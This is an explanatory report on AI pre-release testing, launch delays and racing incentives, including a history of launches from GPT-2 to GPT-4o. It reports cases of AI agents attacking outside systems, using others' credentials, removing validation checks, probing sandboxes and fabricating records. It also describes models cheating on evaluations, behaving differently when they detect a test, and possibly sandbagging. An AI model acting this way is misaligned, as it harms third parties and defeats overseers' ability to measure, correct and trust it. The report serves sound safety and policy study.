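# Pre-release testing after AI security incidents: can AI companies credibly hold back a model launch?

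## What pre-release testing is and what it means to hold a model back

Pre-release testing means examining an AI model before customers can use it. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as writing working cyberattacks, as well as unauthorized behaviour and weaknesses in the safeguards around the model. If the results are bad, or too unclear to rely on, the developer can hold the model back by launching it later, giving it only to selected users, or cancelling the launch.

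The practice drew wide attention in the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into real computer systems while their developers were still training or testing them. In the most serious case, a swarm of agents (models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work and held back some models, and commentators began to ask how outsiders could tell what those decisions meant in practice.

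### From pretraining to launch

A model of this kind starts with pretraining, the longest stage, in which it acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL) training, the model attempts tasks, often with tools, and receives a reward when it completes them. Throughout this process, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and testers can work on any of them. The company's staff may also start using a promising checkpoint for their daily work. This is called internal deployment, and it can last for months, whether or not a launch follows.

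Testing therefore happens at several points on the path to release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes how the company tracks signs of misbehaviour from step to step during RL training and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The company also runs fixed sets of test tasks on successive models to compare one generation with the next. It monitors internal use as well, where models do real work with substantial access to tools, computing power and the company's own systems.

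Outside testers usually see less of this. When METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final checkpoint, late in the process. A launch can also happen in stages. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-5.6*, on his blog thezvi, that OpenAI used a limited preview of that model family to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work.

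### What the tests measure

Tests of dangerous abilities measure the most a model can do in a field like hacking or biology. Testers give it problems and count how many it solves. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI offers for security work, completed 95% of its assigned tasks in a test against business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the tester may have missed the right prompt or tool, or a safeguard may have blocked the attempt. That is presumably why OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" copy of GPT-5.6 Sol.

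Tests of unauthorized behaviour check whether a model misbehaves when nobody has asked it to. OpenAI tests whether agents bypass explicit denials, attack systems outside their task, conceal obstacles from users, expose sensitive data, or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. A common design is the honeypot, a task with a forbidden shortcut left open. Business Today reported that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time in one honeypot test, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor.

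Safeguard tests attack a model's protections: its learned refusals, the misuse classifiers (separate programs that watch requests and answers and block dangerous ones), and the checks on user accounts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists safeguard and ability tests among the things outsiders should examine as additional evidence for a developer's claims. Protections can get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards) less well than before, and it adjusted which requests they refuse.

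How a company responds to a test result depends on its safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. The company reports its test results and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes with the model. According to passages from the November 2026 card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, its High threshold for biology and chemistry, and its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

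OpenAI released the model despite its Critical rating in cybersecurity, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. In these documents, "Critical" does not mean "too dangerous to launch". GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating, but OpenAI at first offered it only to selected security teams and partners, so the rating alone did not determine who would get access.

### Why an incident argues for longer testing

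If a model breaks into a stranger's server after its company's tests found nothing alarming, the company learns that this particular failure exists and that its tests missed it. The second is arguably worse news, because the company was relying on the same tests for everything else. Amodei adds a reason not to wait for a more harmful incident. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, he says, but a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done a great deal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), though this is one executive's judgement and nobody has measured the risk.

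With more weeks, testers could look for rarer failures. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 3/*p* runs. If the honeypot result above is read as a share of runs, GPT-6 Cyber left its bounds in 0.07% of them, so a tester would need about 4,300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A failure ten times rarer would take about 43,000. Running that many tests can be slow because some agent tasks last for hours, but a product with many users will reach those numbers quickly. OpenAI also says that rare failures may require prolonged observation.

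A directed search can work better than repeating the same test. OpenAI gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power and lets them change a task, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI says these audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, trying to cross the boundary of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Each discovery can then become a fixed test for later models, but creating that test also takes time.

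Outside testing takes even longer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that under an agreement of November 2026, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their overseers, whether hard testing can draw out such behaviour, whether it has already occurred in internal use, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. A delay of a few weeks is too short for work on that scale.

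A company may also hold a model back to repair it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had taken an unreleased model offline to build new safeguards after problems in internal use. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised the shutdown and the candour of the report, but doubted that monitoring alone would keep working as models improve.

The idea of tying a pause to test results is older than these incidents. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer whose model fails a set of evaluations should stop certain research and development. Other developers would learn of the discovery and pause related work, and each would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to study for the faults that matter. He argues that today's models are full of evidence about what goes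 wrong, so developers could use the extra time.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the major labs already test before release and bring in third parties. Their testing may lack "teeth", meaning some result that would actually stop a launch. If no result would do that, a longer test period adds material to the system card but doesn't change the decision.

### What a later launch would not have prevented

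The incidents of 2026 happened before launch, so no customer had to be involved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes them as test versions of the companies' technology getting into third-party platforms. Even if OpenAI had delayed every launch by six months, its agents could still have attacked Hugging Face.

More testing may add to this risk. A test of hacking ability tells a capable model to attack a target, sometimes with the normal safeguards switched off, and every extra week of such tests is more time in which the model might escape. Containment measures such as sealed test environments, close monitoring and restricted connections help reduce the risk. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. Delaying a launch after an incident of this kind does not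 address the risk by itself.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, also limits how useful the extra tests are. If the model acts differently when it detects a test, the results no longer measure how it will act in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It showed 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked each model questions about which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family always did best. *Like US models, Chinese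 AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months.

Evidence is patchier on whether models suspect a test unasked, and act on that suspicion, than on whether they can spot one when asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later on. They treat voiced suspicion as a lower bound on awareness, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. For its newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and looked for cases in which awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card as reporting such cases in 43% of audit transcripts,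 compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of which way the awareness pushed the model's behaviour, or how far.

It is not obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes it is being observed. One would expect better behaviour, and a small experiment on Fable 5.2, a sister model of Mythos 5.2, fits that expectation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in a honeypot, where it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

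A larger study at OpenAI found the reverse. It compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real sessions of Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that the models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their written reasoning named the right aim, but only 22.8% of the time when it named the opposite aim, resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones. Still, models that did better in the test also tended to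 do better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful for ranking models even though its absolute scores were misleading.

A model might also "sandbag", or underperform on purpose, to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

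These problems weaken the statistical case for longer testing. More runs reduce random error, but they don't reduce an error that every run shares. If a model can recognise the test, it can do so in all 43,000 runs. For a delay to produce better evidence, testers would have to use it to make their environments more realistic and check the results against real use. OpenAI concedes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers would have to keep updating their environments.

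### A measurement that would not settle

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated in some runs, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen in any public model on the same setup. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

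| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three values is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR regarded none of them as robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The outside check therefore relied partly on the developer's own figures when the independent measurement failed. Extra weeks might have let METR write tasks with fewer loopholes, but they would not have settled how to score attempts in which the model cheated.

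Sol was not unusual. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it put through cybersecurity tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

METR found Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring because it was overt and OpenAI caught and shared it, which suggested that worse tendencies would also be discovered. But METR wrote that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to evade detection. Telling whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehavior requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-launch testing does not provide.

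### Different ways of holding back

News reports tend to call all of these decisions a "pause". They stop different things.

A delay postpones the release without changing the model. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A restricted release gives the model to a chosen group, usually under extra conditions. Anthropic did this in April 2026, giving Claude Mythos Preview to cybersecurity firms so that they could patch important software before attackers had a similar model. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* called the model the first since GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely.

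Cancellation is the most drastic of the three, though to customers it can look much like a delay. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization and at telling users what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later. Testers cannot assume that their old results apply to the replacement, because it is a different model.

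Pausing training is different from holding a model back, because a company that pauses training stops making or improving a model but can still sell finished ones. OpenAI also paused training for its most capable systems that autumn. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January.

Limits on internal use restrict what a company's own staff and systems may do with a model, regardless of what customers can do with it. Examples include OpenAI's shutdown of its internal model in July and the 14-day wait that Anthropic introduced in November before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. Given where the 2026 incidents took place, training pauses and limits on internal use come closer to addressing the cause than any change to a launch date, but they are also harder for outsiders to observe.

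### Six questions to ask of each case

1. What triggered the decision? It may have been an incident, a test result, a missing safeguard, or no specific event. Anthropic described its six-week pretraining delay as a proactive step and said that it was not responding to a particular risk.

2. Who found the problem? If the developer's own tests caught it, the tests worked at least once. If the victim of a break-in noticed first, they did not.

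3. Who decided? Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A willing developer can change its mind. A requirement needs someone else with the power to block a launch.

4. What did the wait cost? Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds were also due to buy that day. A cheap delay is poor evidence of what a company would do when waiting is expensive.

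5. What did the company launch meanwhile? A firm can hold back one model and sell another that is nearly as capable, and Anthropic kept releasing new models through the autumn.

6. What could outsiders check? Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining and nobody will see the day it starts. There is one partial exception. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, and on that ground even this critic believes that something really moved.

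## Why a promise to delay a launch is hard to keep

A company that promises six more weeks of testing does not yet know how much business it will lose by waiting. By the third week, a rival may have launched a similar model, customers may be signing contracts elsewhere, and the tests may have found nothing. Launching immediately would then be more profitable than waiting, even if the company meant what it said. Economists call this a commitment problem. Rivals, customers and regulators can anticipate it, so they have reason to doubt the promise from the start.

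The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

### What makes a promise believable

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how someone can convince others that he will do something he would later prefer not to do. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will stop at $16,000. Saying so is not enough, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then believe him, because paying $16,001 would cost him $21,001, which is more than his $20,000 limit.

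The same logic applies to promises. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other party could not hold it to its promises.

He adds some practical conditions. A company can stake its reputation on a promise only if the public can see both the promise and the outcome. Visible loopholes weaken the promise, and so does a third party who might agree to cancel the bet. The terms also need a fixed starting point. In 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not set the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished any country. Similarly, if a company announces a "delay" without having announced a launch date,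 nobody can check whether it has delayed anything.

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented, but they show how the incentives work. Waiting pays if

p × q × H > c × t

where p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, q is the chance that extra testing finds and fixes it, H is the cost of the fault to whoever decides, c is the weekly cost of waiting and t is the number of weeks.

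Let p = 0.05, q = 0.5, c = $150 million and t = 6. Waiting costs the company $900 million. If the company would bear $10 billion of the harm, waiting saves it an expected $250 million, so it launches. If the full harm to society is $100 billion, the expected saving is $2.5 billion, and society would want the company to wait. (Society's own cost of waiting may differ from $900 million. Users go without the model, but some of the sales that the company loses go to its rivals.)

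Suppose the company had expected little competition when it made the promise and estimated c at $30 million. A six-week delay would have cost $180 million, less than the $250 million saving, so the promise was sincere. Then a rival launched and c rose to $150 million.

| Change to the example | Expected saving to the company | Cost of waiting | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | $900 million | No |
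| Liability raises the company's share of the harm to $40 billion | $1 billion | $900 million | Yes |
| Rivals also wait, and c falls to $20 million | $250 million | $120 million | Yes |
| Tests catch and fix every fault (q = 1) | $500 million | $900 million | No |
| Tests catch and fix 80% of faults and take two weeks | $400 million | $300 million | Yes |
| An incident raises p to 0.2 | $1 billion | $900 million | Yes |

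Liability would make waiting worthwhile for the company only if it had to bear more than $36 billion, over a third of the total harm. It may not have that much money. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that if a company's ability to pay caps the cost of a catastrophe, we might expect the company to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

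Better tests help less than one might expect unless they are also faster, because even a perfect six-week test isn't worth $900 million to this company.

The row about rivals depends on how they would respond if the company launched early. If they would stop waiting as soon as it launched, the company would gain little by going first. If they would keep waiting, it could win their customers, and giving up that gain is part of c. Restraint by rivals can therefore make the company more tempted to break its promise.

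The formula also treats testing as all or nothing, when in practice testers tend to find less with each extra week. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates the value of extending a development pause by one month. It multiplies the safety knowledge gained in that month by the danger still ahead, then subtracts the danger of keeping the existing model around for another month. In its illustrative starting case, one month lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The subtraction matters for launch delays too, since a company may keep using the unreleased model internally while it waits.

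### What rivals do to caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so more precautions mean a lower score. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

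A team that succeeds gets 1, and the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster gives every team 0. If e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ is at least en. Adding teams lowers s because each team wins less often, so the extra risk it takes leads to disaster less often.

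The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2. A μ of 2 means the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about teams' capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous here. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the second team is and cuts its precautions if the gap is small. Public information can be safer than private information, however, when enmity and μ are both low. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk if μ is high. Still, the result is a problem for pre-release testing, because rivals can also use published scores to see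 how close they are.

The model has one race and one choice of safety level per team, while real companies launch repeatedly and watch each other. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, think repetition makes cooperation easier because a company can build trust early and punish a rival that cheats. They also argue that drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the consequences of failure.

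They list five things that favour cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss if a company cooperates alone, a small gain from cheating, and a large loss if everyone cheats. Trust may have to be very high. In the invented example, suppose waiting costs $20 million a week if rivals also wait and $150 million if they don't. Waiting then pays only if the company is more than 83% sure that its rivals will wait.

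### Newer models of pausing

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that can each stop development permanently.

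If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger of continuing eventually outweighs the profit, the race ends at a definite point without any contract. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and will prefer to stop as well. But both firms may race until disaster if detection is too slow or if neither trusts the other to be rational. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

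In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists model firms that can pause and resume. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm's new abilities stay hidden until it deploys them, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This suggests a problem with holding back a launch while development continues, since rivals can't easily tell whether the company is being cautious or quietly pulling ahead.

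The two papers and the 2013 race model reach different conclusions about information partly because they cover different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is close behind encourages a company to hurry, but learning that the rival has really stopped makes it safer for the company to stop too.

One company's restraint may not change much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research spending lengthens it to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway and the industry gets only part of the benefit. These numbers are illustrative,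 because the 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario and Gan set the strength of competition so that labs would race at the assumed speed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when a catastrophe would hit every player, the fear of coming second can cancel out the benefit of waiting, however large the catastrophe. If so, telling companies that the danger is greater than they thought may not slow them down.

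Other work considers the same problem between countries. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), such restraint depends on whether each country can react in time if the other secretly resumes development.

### The "race to the top"

In all these models, caution puts a company at a disadvantage. Amodei thinks it can also help the company, and calls the effect a "Race to the Top". He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. In the invented example, a reputation for caution worth more than $650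 million would make the six-week wait profitable.

In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that compete on safety invest more in it than they would if they coordinated, but competition also lowers their profits and leaves them less to invest. Askell and colleagues argue that the market rewards safety only when customers can judge it, which is hard with complex AI systems. They also say that coming second has advantages, such as learning from the leader's research, so a delay may hurt a company less than it fears.

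Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the field. thezvi argues that Anthropic's example induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to "the top", which is a bad trade if the top is still not safe enough. He likes the recruiting story but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of the practice's importance.

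Amodei's evidence is his own account of his company's recruiting. Even if he is right, the effect should be strongest for practices that recruits and customers can see. A company gets little credit for an extra month of testing that nobody knows about, and if it announces the extra month publicly, it may get much of the credit before the month is over.

### Devices that could make a promise believable

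- A date published in advance. If a company names its planned launch date and the length of any delay beforehand, outsiders have something to measure against. This costs almost nothing, but it only reveals a broken promise.

- Outside verification. An assessor can confirm that the tests took place and that the company kept to any limits on internal use. The assessor must have reasons not to look away. Askell and colleagues compare two industry schemes, one for American nuclear plants and one for chemical companies. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions.

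- Costly penalties. In the invented example, the company gains $650 million by launching early, so a smaller penalty would not stop it. The payment must also go to someone who won't waive it. A government could instead block the launch outright. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sees many huge problems with that power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks in the public's interest.

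- Conditional pledges. Each company promises to wait if the others do, which reduces the risk of waiting alone. In one version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor tests every company's models and calls the joint pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that this may function like an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which raises an antitrust problem. A pause that the law required would not violate antitrust rules. Schelling suggests splitting a large exchange of promises into small steps, so that nobody risks much before seeing whether the others keep their word.

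- Protection for whistleblowers. Staff may know that a test was cut short or that the company is using a "paused" model internally. If they can report it without losing their jobs or shares, the company can't count on breaking its promise in secret.

A binding promise can also delay a launch longer than necessary. If testers clear a model in the second week, a fixed six-week wait wastes a month. The company could promise to wait for a test result instead of a date, but then somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough. If the company decides, it can still talk itself into launching.

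## Launches delayed and launches hurried, 2019 to 2025

Before 2026, AI companies usually decided for themselves whether a model was ready. OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2 in 2019, but tested GPT-4o for only one week in 2024. Most of the known delays became public because companies announced them, and most of the known hurried launches because employees complained, so the record of both is probably incomplete.

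### GPT-2: nine months in four stages

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. The company said it would not release the full version and published a much smaller one instead. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote that people could use such a model to produce fake news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing.

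No incident had occurred, and the full model had not failed a test. OpenAI was trying to anticipate misuse, and it admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that waiting would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. (Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the authors.)

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next.

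| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released (parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could be misused |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of similar ability |
| August | 774 million | Outside partners were studying the risks of the full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | There was no strong evidence of misuse so far |

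Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last stage to November 5.

OpenAI used the time for research. It gave the full model to four research institutions, which studied whether readers believed its text, how extremists might use it, what biases it had, and whether software could detect its output. The Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own material) to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that was about 95% accurate, but it had said in August that a deployed detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

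OpenAI released the full model anyway. It cited the lack of evidence of misuse and a survey in which readers gave text from different versions a credibility score out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version, so the last step seemed to add little. But this argument compares each release only with the one before, and several small steps can add up to a large one. OpenAI had said in August that its partners' findings could change the plan, but it didn't say how bad they would have to be.

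By November other organisations had released larger models, so the delay no longer kept this level of ability from anyone. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Waiting also cost OpenAI little revenue, as it did not yet sell access to its models. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers at the time thought the decision to delay was a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt.

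Outsiders could check more about GPT-2's release than about most later cases. In February, OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it did. Anyone could download each version and see when it came out. More than five groups also told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, so they could study a similar model without OpenAI's permission.

### The first Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic has said it held back its first Claude model in 2022. It had not announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay. If the account is right, the delay may have been expensive, because Anthropic might otherwise have had a chatbot on the market before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

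Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, testers had six months to examine it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) describes how OpenAI also brought in outside specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks to work with early versions of the model.

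Those six months of testing were not necessarily a delay, although people often cite them as an example of restraint. OpenAI had not announced a release date, and the model was still changing while the specialists tested it. The company also had ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, to offer in the meantime. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to deploy their own systems, and Google launched its chatbot Bard in the same month as GPT-4.

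### The reported test of GPT-4 in India

GPT-4 may have reached some members of the public before its safety review was complete. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021. Microsoft says the companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. It also says they applied this process to GPT-4.

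In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed the board. In the version printed by the NZ Herald, he said that Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that the board had not approved the test. He said the board learned of it through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

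Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. A later version of the article, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), says he "initially denied" the claims, which suggests Microsoft's account changed.

Other reporting supports parts of the story. Fortune (2023) wrote that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot's problems months before it alarmed American journalists in February 2023. Microsoft told Semafor that month that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models". Neither report shows that GPT-4 was involved, but Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, whose book on OpenAI draws on insider accounts, reports that it was. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, OpenAI's chief executive failed to tell his board that Microsoft had tested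 GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and told the directors that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one.

Hagey's sources and Kokotajlo's may overlap, so their accounts may not be independent confirmations. If the story is true, Microsoft could give users access to the model without the review board's consent, even though the companies had agreed on thresholds. OpenAI's directors could not rely on what its chief executive told them about the reviews, and the public had even less information.

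### GPT-4o and the one-week test

GPT-4o, due to launch in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its written safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, found that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from staff. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed up the testing. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

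OpenAI confirmed the one-week testing period, but a member of its preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests. He acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to work. Staff had rehearsed the process beforehand and scheduled human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokeswoman said that the company "didn't cut corners", that it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and that it would allow more time in future.

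If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI also planned to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible, because a bad result would not have forced the company to choose between safety and its launch date. But the plan depended on someone recognising a bad result in time. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

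No evidence has emerged that the short test missed a catastrophic ability in GPT-4o, and employees had expected the model to pass. The complaint was that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date before anyone had seen the results. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders learned how long the tests took only because people inside the company talked to a newspaper.

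More time would not have fixed every fault. A later update made GPT-4o too eager to please its users. OpenAI said that its standard evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so another month of the same tests would probably have given the same result. OpenAI withdrew the update, which it could do because the model ran on its own servers.

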